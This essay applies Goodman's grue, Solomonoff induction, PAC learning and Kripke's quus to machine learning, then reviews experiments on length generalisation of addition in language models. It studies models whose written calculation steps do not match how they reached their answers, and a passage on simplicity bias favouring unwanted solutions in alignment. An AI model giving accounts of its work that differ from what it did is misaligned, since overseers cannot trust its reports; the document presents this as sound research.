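To separate the two hypotheses, a learner needs a finer measure of simplicity. The usual one is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs the data x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because the program has to contain the list. No procedure can compute K in general, so researchers estimate it by compressing the data.

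In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on this idea. It gives each hypothesis h a weight proportional to 2^−K(h), so every additional bit halves the weight. If "all emeralds are grue" takes ten more bits than "all emeralds are green", it starts out 1,024 times less probable, which is close to the thousandfold preference in the previous section's example.

The length of a program depends on the language. An *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages P and Q there is a constant c such that

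|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in P that runs programs written in Q. Putting the interpreter in front of a Q program for x gives a P program for x. The interpreter has a fixed length, so it adds the same number of bits for every x. If x takes a billion bits to describe, an interpreter of a few thousand bits makes little difference.

But the emerald hypotheses are short. Suppose that in a language with built-in words for green and blue, "all green" takes 100 bits and "all grue" takes 140, because the program must also contain the date and a second color. In a language with built-in words for grue and bleen, the lengths are reversed. Each hypothesis's length changes by 40 bits between the languages, so the theorem holds with any c of 40 or more. Yet "all green" is about a trillion times more probable than "all grue" under the first language and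 about a trillion times less probable under the second. As before, green emeralds examined before t do not change either ratio.

Someone who uses the grue language will notice the mistake as soon as he sees a green emerald that nobody examined before t. Solomonoff's method guarantees that such mistakes eventually stop. Suppose the learner always makes the prediction with the most total weight behind it. Each mistake then eliminates hypotheses that hold at least half of the remaining weight. If the weights add up to at most one and the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^−140, the learner can make at most 140 mistakes. This bound does not restrict when they happen, so one of them may happen at t.

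Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves a general version of the problem. For any finite set of hypotheses that fit a finite body of data, and any ranking of them by length, some language produces that ranking. The proof is short because a language is a rule that assigns hypotheses to strings, so its designer can give the shortest strings to whichever hypotheses she likes. Muhlstein also argues that no language is the simplest overall, since each is the simplest by its own measure and every other language needs an interpreter. This is Goodman's point about the two pairs of color words, applied to programming languages.

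A language with a date in 2036 built into it is contrived, but that judgment relies on knowledge about the world or about people, not on description length. Scorzato's requirement that a theory's basic quantities be directly measurable is one way to use such knowledge to limit the choice of language. Wolpert similarly argues that attempts to refute his theorem with description length assume a particular prior and then show that some learners do better under it.

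### What a random sample guarantees

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, accepts that choosing grue over green as a basic word could change what Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, predicts about emeralds. But he calls grue a "small-n effect", where n is the size of the learning problem. Switching vocabularies may make every description ten times longer, or may only add a single definition of green, but it does not change how quickly descriptions grow as problems get larger, which Aaronson thinks matters more. The choice of language has a larger effect when languages differ in what they can express. Someone without differential equations could use Newton's mechanics only through an enormous table of solutions, and might find it as clumsy as Ptolemy's epicycles. Aaronson regards that as an objective gap in the person's mathematics.

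This is a good reason not to worry about vocabulary in large problems, but Goodman's riddle is a small problem, and so are many choices between two rules that differ in one condition.

Aaronson also describes a guarantee that does not require anyone to rank hypotheses by length. It comes from the theory of *probably approximately correct* learning, which Leslie Valiant began in 1984. Before seeing any data, the learner fixes a finite class H of functions that contains the target. Some process then draws m examples independently from a distribution D. Suppose the learner is willing to accept an error rate of ε on new inputs from D, and a probability δ that the sample turns out to be misleading. It needs

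m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples, where |H| is the number of functions in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits all m examples will then have an error rate of at most ε.

To see why, take a function whose error rate is above ε. It gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such functions, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is less than |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

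Suppose H contains 2^100 functions, about 10^30, and ε and δ are both 0.01. Then ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so m is 73.9/0.01, or about 7,400 examples. Squaring the number of functions to 2^200 only raises the requirement to about 14,300. A description of 100 bits is enough to identify any function in a class of 2^100. The result therefore supports a version of Occam's razor, in which a function that fits the sample is unlikely to have done so by luck if the class allows only short descriptions.

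The theorem is consistent with Wolpert's because it assumes that the target belongs to H. If the learner instead lets H contain every function on N inputs, then |H| is 2^N and the formula requires more than 69 examples per possible input when ε is 0.01. With that many examples, the learner has already seen most of the inputs.

Restricting the learner to a class of functions does not determine which vocabulary to use. A class of 2^100 functions can contain both "all green" and "all grue", and the guarantee then holds for both. If D produces only emeralds examined before t, both hypotheses have an error rate of zero on it, as the four mail rules did at the original office. The color of the next emerald after t stays undetermined whether the jewelers have examined 7,400 green emeralds or 7 billion.

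Aaronson considers this the most serious drawback of the theorem. He compares the learning it describes to a student preparing for an exam by solving last year's problems. It does not describe a physicist who predicts a phenomenon unlike any observed before, and he calls a mathematical account of that kind of learning an open problem. He also notes that the theorem does not tell the learner how to find a function that fits. For some classes, an efficient method for doing so would also break widely used codes.

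### The preferences of neural networks

Researchers can measure whether a particular learner favors simple functions. Goldblum and colleagues credit Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues with observing such a bias in 2018 in neural networks that classify inputs. Mingard and colleagues, a group that includes Valle-Pérez, measured it in the system of seven yes/no features described earlier. Each function in that system is a list of 128 labels, and there are 2^128 such lists, about 3 × 10^38. They set an untrained network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity with a method from file compression that counts how often a new pattern appears in the list.

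In a typical network, the probability of a function roughly halved with each additional bit of complexity. The number of functions roughly doubles with each bit, so the two effects nearly cancel, and the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, whereas a learner that picked functions at random would almost always pick a complex one. Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias toward simplicity by starting from larger random weights. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but the weaker bias did not offset the growth in the number of functions, and the trained network often settled on functions more complex than the target.

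The bias before training matters because, as with green and grue, the examples cannot change the relative weights of the functions that fit them. Engineers do not train networks by applying Bayes' rule, but Mingard and colleagues report that ordinary training reached the fitting functions with frequencies close to the probabilities the rule gives them.

They also compared this preference with a strict limit, discarding every function above a certain complexity. Predictions were best when the limit equaled the target's complexity. A lower limit often left no function that fit the labels. As they raised the limit above the target's complexity, the learner with no bias became steadily less accurate, while the accuracy of the strongly biased network barely changed. An engineer with a strongly biased network therefore does not need to know in advance how complex the target is.

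Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in language models, which predict the next piece of a text. They generated number sequences from formulas built out of addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 models gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. Training on human text could explain this, so they also tested untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2, with random weights. These copies produced simple, repetitive strings made from two symbols far more often than chance would, and trained copies had a stronger preference for such strings.

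These experiments show a bias that exists before training, but only relative to the researchers' measures of simplicity. Mingard and colleagues say that other standard measures give similar results, and none of those has a date like 2036 built in. People also choose how to encode the data, so a network that prefers constant labels would presumably predict blue from Ben's file in the previous section.

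### The claim that learning cannot produce a safe system

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes much further, concluding from the gap between examples and rules that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". Yao argues that engineers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for good behavior in the real world, but that teaching a model a rule requires comprehensive examples that mark the rule's boundaries. To produce those examples, engineers would already have to know what the rule requires in every context, which is what they could not write down.

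The premise about comprehensive examples fails. If "comprehensive" means that the examples cover every context, learning does not need them. In the calculation above, 7,400 random examples were enough to reduce the error to 1 percent for a class of 10^30 functions, regardless of the number of inputs. If the word means that the examples are a fair sample of the contexts the model will meet, learning does need them, but people can produce them without listing every context, because they can judge cases whose rule they cannot state. That ability was Nilsson's first reason for using machine learning.

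Because Yao says "perfect", the conclusion is easier to defend as a claim about guarantees. The formula for m has ε in the denominator, so no finite random sample guarantees an error rate of zero. Yao thinks high-impact systems will need error rates of one in a billion or less, which would take about 74 billion random examples for the same class of functions. Engineers can use fewer examples if they look for rare cases on purpose, since two well-chosen labels are enough to determine the mail filter's rule. But they still have to think of the cases, and no sample covers contexts that its source never produces. Even without a guarantee, a learner whose bias suits the task can learn exactly the intended function from a few examples, as the points-based filter did when its six labels left only one possible rule.

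Yao also offers five mathematical arguments as confirmation, one of which counts functions. If only one of the 2^(2^m) yes/no functions on m features is safe, then the safe share is vanishingly small. This share measures how likely training is to find the safe function only if training is equally likely to find any function, which is the assumption of equal weights again. Yao's example of a safe function is the one that always outputs zero. No function is simpler, so it is among those that the networks of Mingard and colleagues favored most. Yao later writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility" but a description of constraints, which is easier to accept than the opening argument.

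### Simple functions and intended functions

A bias toward simplicity brings a learner closer to the intended function only if that function is simple. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the function that the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. It fit every training label but missed some of the target's complexity on other inputs.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain how the same preference could work against people who are trying to align an AI system. They consider a network that could settle on either a simple solution that its designers do not want or a more complex one that they do. They use a result from Bayesian statistics in which a solution's score after n examples is approximately

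−(n × loss + λ × ln n).

The loss measures how badly the solution fits the data. λ measures its complexity, and is lower when a larger region of weights gives nearly the same performance. Suppose that the unwanted solution's loss is 0.001 higher per example than the intended solution's, but its λ is lower by 10. Its lower complexity then outweighs its worse fit until n, the number of examples, reaches about 117,000. If the two solutions fit the training distribution equally well, the loss term is the same for both, and the simpler solution's advantage keeps growing with n. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism, since the result concerns Bayesian learning and ordinary training may differ.

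The intended function can have the same form as grue. Suppose a country passes a law that raises a payroll tax from 20 to 25 percent at the start of 2036, and a company trains a program on its payroll records from before then. The company wants a function that gives 20 percent before 2036 and 25 percent from then on. A learner that prefers constant rates will fit all the records and go on deducting 20 percent. The same preference for constancy gives the right answer about emeralds, and in both cases the records up to the end of 2035 contain no change. The correct rate for 2036 depends on the law, which is not among the training examples.

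## Kripke's quus: what makes one rule the intended one

In the payroll example, anyone can look up the correct deduction for 2036 in the law, but the engineer with the mail filter has no such document. If there is a correct label for a colleague's request for money, some fact about what the engineer meant has to make it correct. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke argued that it is very hard to say what such a fact would consist in, even for a rule as familiar as addition.

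Kripke took the argument from Wittgenstein but thought Wittgenstein might not have approved of his version, so philosophers often credit it to an imaginary author called "Kripkenstein". The argument develops a remark in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because people can interpret any action as following the rule.

### The answer to 68 + 57

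Suppose that Maria has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic tells her that the answer is 5. He says that whenever she used the plus sign in the past she meant quus, which Kripke writes as ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

All of Maria's earlier answers fit both functions. Most people have added numbers above 57, but everyone has a largest number they have added, and the skeptic can place his cutoff beyond it.

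The skeptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but asks whether Maria's plus sign stood for the function that gives sums. *Kripkenstein*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the difference with the equation "10111 + 1 = 11000", which is true in base two but false in base ten, however good the writer is at arithmetic. People could have agreed to use the plus sign for quus, just as they could have agreed to write numbers in base two, so if Maria meant plus, something must have made her sign mean plus rather than quus.

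The skeptic can agree that Maria will say 125 today and for the rest of her life. He claims that she will be wrong each time, because 5 is the answer that accords with what she meant. Waiting therefore can't settle her case as it can in Goodman's, where people can eventually see the color of a stone that nobody has examined. The skeptic also lets Maria assume a perfect memory and full knowledge of everything that has ever gone on in her mind and behavior. If she still can't find anything that makes 125 the right answer, he concludes that there is nothing to find.

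Kripke's skeptic asks about the past only because he needs words with a settled meaning to state his challenge. But if nothing made Maria mean plus yesterday, nothing makes her mean it now.

Kripke set two conditions for an answer. The fact Maria cites must rule out quus, and it must show why she is justified in saying 125, not just why she says it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), most philosophers accept the first condition but disagree about what the second involves. Some think that meaning plus obliges Maria to give sums, and others deny that meaning creates obligations at all.

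### Facts that might settle it

Maria might say that she learned a rule, not a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The skeptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount". Quounting a heap gives the same result as counting it, unless the heap was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. Then the result is 5. If Maria explains "count" with another rule, the skeptic reinterprets the words of that rule too. The school method of adding in columns and carrying has the same problem, and *Kripkenstein* adds that many people who mean addition couldn't state any such method.

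She could also appeal to a law of arithmetic. She has always accepted that (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) for all numbers, and quus breaks this law: (30 ⊕ 30) ⊕ 1 is 5, while 30 ⊕ (30 ⊕ 1) is 61. But the law excludes quus only if it holds for *all* numbers, and the skeptic can say that her "all" covered only the numbers she had dealt with.

A more promising candidate is Maria's *disposition*, her tendency to respond in a certain way if asked. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and Maria was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. That rules out Kripke's original quus. But some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and she has no disposition to add those. The skeptic therefore proposes *skaddition*, which gives the sum of any two numbers that Maria could handle in her lifetime and 5 for any other pair. Her dispositions fit skaddition and addition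 equally well.

It doesn't help Maria to say what she would answer with a much larger brain and a much longer life. Kripke pointed out that nobody knows what such a person would do, and that she might go insane. If Maria adds that this person would also carry out her present intentions, she is assuming what she has to explain.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. People would normally say that he means addition and gets it wrong, but if his dispositions determined what he meant, he would mean some other function and 28 would be correct. Kripke's main, more general objection was that a disposition concerns what a person will say, whereas what she means determines what she *should* say.

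Kripke made a similar argument about machines. Someone might build an adding machine and say that it embodies what he means by "plus". If he is referring to its program, the skeptic can reinterpret the program's symbols, just as he reinterpreted "count". If he is referring to the physical object, it can handle only numbers up to some size, and it can break down when wires melt or gears slip. People can call an answer a malfunction only if they know what the designer wanted the machine to do, because another designer might have wanted the gears to slip at exactly that point. The machine therefore can't establish what its designer meant.

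Kripke rejected the common answer that Maria meant plus because plus is simpler. He argued that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact about which one is right, and the skeptic denies that there is. Besides, Maria doesn't learn what she means by looking for the simplest explanation of her own past behavior.

Lewis gives a stronger version of this answer, based on his idea of natural properties. He proposed that a word refers to the most natural of the things that fit how people use it, so naturalness is part of what makes a word mean what it does. He calls quadding "worse by a disjunction" because its definition has an extra case. On this view, it is a fact that Maria meant addition, since nothing in her mind amounts to an intention to treat large numbers differently. But Paul Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that covers both physical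 properties and mathematical functions. It is also unclear why Maria should usually be the authority on what she means if the answer depends on how natural various functions are.

Finally, Kripke argued that meaning plus isn't an experience with its own distinctive feel. Even if a particular kind of headache accompanied every thought of the plus sign, it wouldn't give anyone a reason to answer 125. A mental picture of a green patch has the same limitation, since the person still has to know which other things count as matching it.

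### The community's answer

The skeptic concludes that if no fact makes one rule the intended one, nobody means anything by any word. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable". It is also self-defeating, since it would make the skeptic's own words meaningless.

Kripke found a way out in Wittgenstein. He accepted that no fact about Maria makes it true that she means plus, and asked instead when other people are entitled to say that she does and what use it is to them. They are entitled to say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes look like slips in the same procedure. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would count heavily against her meaning plus. The practice is useful because people depend on one another's answers. For example, a customer who asks a grocer for five apples needs him to count as she does.

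On this account, a person considered alone can't follow a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains this with a Robinson Crusoe who has lived on his island since birth. When he calls something "green", he has only his own confidence to go by, so he can't distinguish being right from seeming right. In a community, others could tell him he was wrong.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community has the same problem as an individual. Its members have also added only finitely many numbers, and their combined dispositions are finite, so the community's behavior fits skaddition too. If whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, then whatever seems right to everyone in a community is right as well. Blackburn also thought that Crusoe could check himself against his own past use. Kripke has a partial defense, because he claimed only that agreement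 entitles people to say that Maria means plus, not that it makes this a fact.

Boghossian and others have objected to that defense. "Say that someone means plus only when her answers agree with yours" is itself a rule. If there is never a fact about what accords with a rule, there is no fact about whether people have obeyed this one, so the rule can't explain what they are entitled to say. George Wilson avoids the problem by reading Kripke's argument as refuting only one picture of meaning, in which a speaker first picks out a function and thereby fixes every later answer. He thinks there are facts about what people mean, but that they get settled over time.

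### Replies that keep the facts

Wittgenstein added that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, and that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". John McDowell made this central to his reply to Kripke. A hiker who has grown up with signposts goes where the sign points without first consulting a second rule about how to read signs. The regress from "plus" to "count" to further rules starts only if understanding a word always means interpreting it. McDowell thought that training in a shared custom makes the hiker's response a case of following the sign. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker agreed that the regress is a mistake but held that one person acting regularly over time is enough for a practice.

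This is a good diagnosis of why further instructions never satisfy the skeptic, but it doesn't answer the plainer question of what makes the custom Maria learned one of adding rather than skadding. McDowell would say that the question is a symptom of the same confusion. That reply is unlikely to satisfy someone who doesn't already share his view.

Other philosophers have tried to repair the dispositional account. Blackburn pointed out that dispositions can extend well beyond what will ever happen. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. He said Maria's tendencies with small numbers likewise extend to enormous ones. Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, whereas Maria might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain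 she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to be world champion.

Jared Warren's 2020 version deals with mistakes. On his view, Maria means plus if she stably gives sums in the great majority of normal situations, when she is clearheaded. "Stably" means that her share of wrong answers falls toward zero as she does more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that someone who meant a function like quus, and reliably got it wrong by giving sums, would have the same disposition. Warren can deny that a clearheaded person could go on getting her own rule wrong indefinitely, as this objection assumes. His account has more trouble with Smith, who is clearheaded and always forgets to carry.

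Paul Horwich answers the complaint that dispositions never imply what anyone should do. He appeals to general principles people already accept, such as "believe what is true". If a community's dispositions make its plus sign stand for addition, then "68 + 57 = 125" is true, and by that principle Maria should accept it.

The remaining option is that meaning plus is a basic fact, which can't be explained in terms of behavior, feelings or anything else. Kripke called this move "desperate" and found it mysterious that a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many cases. Crispin Wright replied that ordinary intentions do this all the time. A landowner who intends to prosecute all trespassers has an intention that applies to people she has never heard of. Colin McGinn added that the lack of a theory about something isn't a good reason to doubt that it exists. The skeptic hasn't proved that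 there are no basic facts about meaning, so this reply can block his conclusion. But it gives no way to find out which function a person means when she herself isn't sure.

### Which function the designer meant

Wright's landowner is like a designer with an intended function, one that maps each person who enters her land to a decision on whether to prosecute. Suppose a burglar lands on her lawn by parachute. She never considered parachutes, but on any ordinary understanding her intention covers him. Now suppose a child climbs the fence to fetch a ball. She may have no idea whether her intention covers the child, and it may not settle the question.

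The skeptic says there is no fact about what she meant. His argument applies equally to the child's case, the burglar's, and any case she had explicitly thought about. We would ordinarily say that the burglar's case is clear and the child's may not be. If the child's case is unclear, that is because her intention doesn't cover it, which can happen even if Kripke's argument fails. A designer needs to know about such gaps but can't use the paradox to find them.

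The same is true of the mail filter. If the engineer had a definite rule in mind, such as "junk if it asks for money", it covers the colleague who asks for money, although she never thought of him. If she labeled the six messages by feel, perhaps nothing about her favors one of the four rules. Lewis's view assigns her the most natural function that fits, unless something in her mind calls for an exception. That could fill some such gaps, but not this one, because the four rules are about equally natural. On Wilson's view, her later answer about the colleague can help settle what her rule was. Someone else who labels mail for the same filter could reasonably answer differently.

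In 2024 two philosophers based a framework for AI alignment on this part of Wittgenstein's work. They argue that rules leave gaps even in mathematics, and that people seldom notice because similar training leads them to fill the gaps alike. They group the sources of this agreement into three nested layers, from individual psychology through social groups to culture. Where these don't settle a case, people disagree. For example, in a chess tournament with one minute per move, a player might knock over some pieces during his turn and put them back. The rules may not cover whether that time counts against him, and a new rule for such accidents will have gaps too.

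A machine doesn't share this background, so it may obey an instruction in a way nobody wanted. If told to store as many oranges as possible, it might squash them. Engineers can add an exception that forbids squashing, or try to list everything else they care about, but neither approach will cover every case. Under the framework, machines should therefore learn from how people carry out instructions in many different situations. In one version, the machine watches people from different backgrounds at work. In another, trainers tell it only whether each attempt was satisfactory, and the machine links these verdicts to the trainers' backgrounds. Another proposal is to train separate systems for different groups. The two philosophers accept that none of these methods determines the right behavior in situations nobody anticipated.

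They are right that labelers from one background may all fill a gap the same way when others would fill it differently, and that collecting judgments more widely will expose this. Their claim that a machine avoids the alignment problem when it forms its own rules by watching people is weaker, because demonstrations and verdicts are training examples too. Many rules will fit them, and the machine can settle on an unintended one. They also contrast flexible people with machines that apply formal rules mechanically, but that describes a handwritten program better than a trained network, since nobody writes down the network's rule for handling a new request.

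### Which rule the model follows

For a trained model, part of the question has a clear answer. Once the weights are fixed, they and the software that runs them determine an output, or a probability for each possible output, for every input the model can accept. People may not know what the model will output for 68 + 57 until they try it, but the output doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Skaddition was a problem for Maria because she was supposed to mean a function that covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. A model that accepts inputs only up to a fixed length computes a function on a finite set, and there is a fact about which function that is.

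People who ask which rule a model follows usually want to know more than this, because a rule determines which outputs are mistakes. Suppose a model adds correctly up to 20 digits and gives nonsense after that. It may be an adding machine that breaks down on long inputs, or it may be computing some other function perfectly, and its outputs would be the same either way. As with Kripke's slipping gears, the engineer calls the nonsense a failure because she wanted addition. Since that standard comes from her intention, even a complete table of the model's behavior would not show what the model ought to have done.

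Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to language models directly. Such models learn a word from the contexts in which people use it, which the researchers describe as a working version of the idea that meaning is use. The training text is then a finite history of use, like Maria's past additions, and they conclude that success on it, or on any finite test, doesn't establish that the model has acquired the rule. They answer several objections:

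- *The model has general dispositions, not a list of memorized cases.* They reply that one can ask how anybody knows that the disposition is for plus and not for quus.
- *An engineer can build in the right bias.* They note a proof that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure. This shows that somebody could program a rule into one. It doesn't show that training will put it there.
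- *A learner can reach the truth eventually.* Suppose that a learner believes "every number in this sequence is positive" until it meets a counterexample, and then changes its mind for good. It will change its mind at most once, and it will end up with the right belief. They reply that this takes for granted that "positive" keeps its meaning as the sequence grows, which is what Kripke's skeptic disputes.
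- *Shared practice fixes the rule.* A speaker lives among people who go on correcting her, they say, while a model under test faces a benchmark, which is a frozen record of judgments about particular cases. They add that the practice determines which answer is correct without explaining what ability produces it.

These replies work against someone who claims to have refuted the skeptic, but an engineer usually claims less. If she says that a model has a disposition to add, she is predicting its answers, and she can support the prediction by testing the model and studying how it works. We can fairly ask what evidence she has, but Kripke's question remains after all the evidence is in. The contrast between people and benchmarks also depends on what engineers do. They can keep correcting a model after they release it, although a fixed test won't show how it responds to correction.

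Barman and colleagues also conclude that people shouldn't expect a model to learn a rule from finite use. That doesn't follow from Kripke's argument. Everyone who can add learned from a finite number of examples, and the skeptic never predicted that they would start answering 5. The researchers did find that models' accuracy collapsed on additions with more digits than those in training, but this is experimental evidence, and a model that kept adding correctly would not resolve the paradox.

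They propose two abilities that would let a learner infer a rule from examples. Abstraction replaces particular numbers with variables, as when someone goes from "16 − 3 − 4" to "a − b − c". Recursion applies a procedure repeatedly to its own result, so that a short procedure covers inputs of any length. Both are sensible to test, but they don't answer the skeptic, who can reinterpret "repeat" as easily as "count". The researchers justify them only on pragmatic grounds.

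Some writers doubt that a model could follow a rule at all. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that a machine can produce all the right sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) treats rules as models that people make of regularities in behavior. On that view, a model may follow a rule just by behaving in a way the rule describes well. The two views disagree about whether to call a model that always gives the right sum a rule-follower, but neither implies a different answer to 68 + 57.

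### What an engineer can ignore

An engineer can assume that she means plus by "plus". The skeptic's doubt applies equally to every word in every specification, so it gives her no reason to prefer one design over another. It also gives her no reason to expect a calculator to output 5, because the skeptic accepts all the facts about what people and machines do. If she needs only correct sums, she can ignore the question of whether the model is really following a rule.

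The regress of interpretations also raises a practical problem that the engineer can't ignore. Suppose she gives up on labeling messages and instead instructs a language model to throw away any message that tries to trick the reader. This is likely to work much better than six labels, because the model has learned from a great deal of text that uses the word "trick". But its handling of a new message still depends on how it has learned to respond to such words, and a longer explanation gives it more words to respond to. McDowell thought that explanations can stop among people because they have learned the same custom. The engineer has to find out whether the model responds as people would.

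She can do that by trying messages and comparing the results with what she wants. If the model throws away a charity's emotional appeal for donations, she will call it an error only if she wanted to keep such appeals. She may never have thought about charities, in which case she will have to decide whether she wants to keep their appeals.

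## Addition in language models: can tests or the weights show which rule was learned?

Unlike junk mail filtering, addition has an agreed right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has ever added. Researchers can therefore train a model on short numbers, test it on longer ones and count the errors without arguing about what the designer wanted.

### Numbers longer than those in training

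In October 2026, Barman and colleagues ran this test on small language models whose weights anyone can download. They trained each model further (fine-tuning) on 50,000 additions with numbers up to a fixed length. They then tested it on new additions, some with numbers of the same lengths and some with longer numbers, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Same lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
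|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with an added code for each number's value | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with each digit's column marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The last two rows show two of six attempts to extend the range. Another gave the smallest models a separate decoder that produces numbers digit by digit. It raised GPT-2's accuracy from 0 to 58 percent on numbers one or two digits longer, but only to 1.4 percent on still longer numbers. The other three attempts used a simpler task, deciding whether every number in a list is positive. The researchers tried writing the procedure into the prompt, training models on the intermediate steps, and changing how the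 network scores the relevance of earlier words. They report that the attempts lengthened the range of correct answers but did not prevent the collapse.

All three versions of Qwen3-0.6B were trained on numbers of the same lengths, so the examples don't explain why one of them got 34 percent of the longest sums right and another got none. Marking the columns shows the network which digits belong together, but doesn't show it how to carry. Barman and colleagues call the marking an inductive bias that accounts for most of the success. They also concede that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent such numbers and whether it can add them. A model trained without a 21st column may be unable to find one, whatever it has learned about carrying.

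### Right answers by the wrong steps

The same researchers took 214 grade-school word problems and paired each with a new problem of the same structure. In one original problem, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the new version, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. A model first had to write a general formula for the original problem, here (a − b − c) × d, and then apply that formula to the new numbers.

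Alibaba's models Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 32 and 8 billion weights, solved 91.6 and 90.2 percent of the new problems when they answered directly. When they used their own formulas, they solved 86.9 and 72.0 percent. A test of direct answers alone would therefore not reveal the 15-point gap that appears when the models use their formulas.

A wrong answer at this stage can come from a bad formula or from bad arithmetic. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the problems. It answered 181 of those correctly with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits. It did about as badly on the large numbers when the researchers gave it the values and didn't ask it to use a formula, so the problem was probably the arithmetic.

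In a further test, the prompt gave the rule for addition: add the last digits of both numbers and the carry, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, drop the last digits, and repeat until none are left. The model had to write down the state of the calculation at every step, and then the sum. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those 90. An appendix seems to report that a more lenient comparison found no correct records, which is hard to reconcile with the 24. On either count, most of the correct sums did not come from the steps the model wrote.

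When adding 55900 and 40560, for example, Qwen3-32B wrote 0 as the next digit of the answer at every step. Its final state would give 100000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96460. Across all lengths, its carries were right in 49.4 percent of steps, about what it would have scored by always writing the same carry.

A model that followed the supplied rule with occasional slips would get far more than half of the carries right, so Qwen3-32B was not following it. It reached the sum some other way, which may work well for short numbers. The test doesn't show what that method was, or whether it would count as addition if it ran without errors.

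### Slips and different rules

A person who adds two 35-digit numbers by hand often gets a digit wrong, and nobody concludes that she means something else by "plus". Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, give a similar account of language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to pick out which earlier pieces of text matter for the next one. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that attention is always slightly off, that these inaccuracies build up over a long task, and that the model makes a mistake when their total crosses a threshold. In a simple case, their formula for accuracy on a task of length c reduces to

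accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²)),

where r measures the noise. If r is 0.0004, the model gets 99.8 percent of 20-digit problems right, 63 percent of 50-digit problems and 22 percent of 100-digit problems. Noise alone can therefore produce near-perfect accuracy up to some length and a steep fall after it.

They tested the general formula on eight tasks and three models, with about 200,000 prompts, and it fit in most cases. In some tasks they wrote the complete algorithm into the prompt, and accuracy still fell along the predicted curve. This suggests that those models had the right procedure but made errors when repeating it many times in a row.

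However, the formula doesn't fit the collapse of the small fine-tuned models. The simple version above predicts that a model with 94 percent accuracy at 15 digits should still have 89 percent at 17. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 94 percent accuracy over the lengths it trained on, but 0.1 percent on numbers one or two digits longer. Even if it got only half of the 15-digit sums right, the formula would predict 42 percent at 17 digits. Something about the end of the training range mattered, beyond the added difficulty of two more columns.

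Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also help to separate a slip from a different rule. Suppose a model gets half of its first answers right. If each answer is like a coin toss, 32 attempts at a problem will almost certainly include a correct one. If the model applies a rule that is wrong for half of the problems, further attempts at those problems won't help. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. The study was about how useful retries are, but the result suggests that some models' errors are much more persistent than others'. Barman and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next word, so repeating a question would have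 produced the same answer whether the error was a slip or the result of a different rule.

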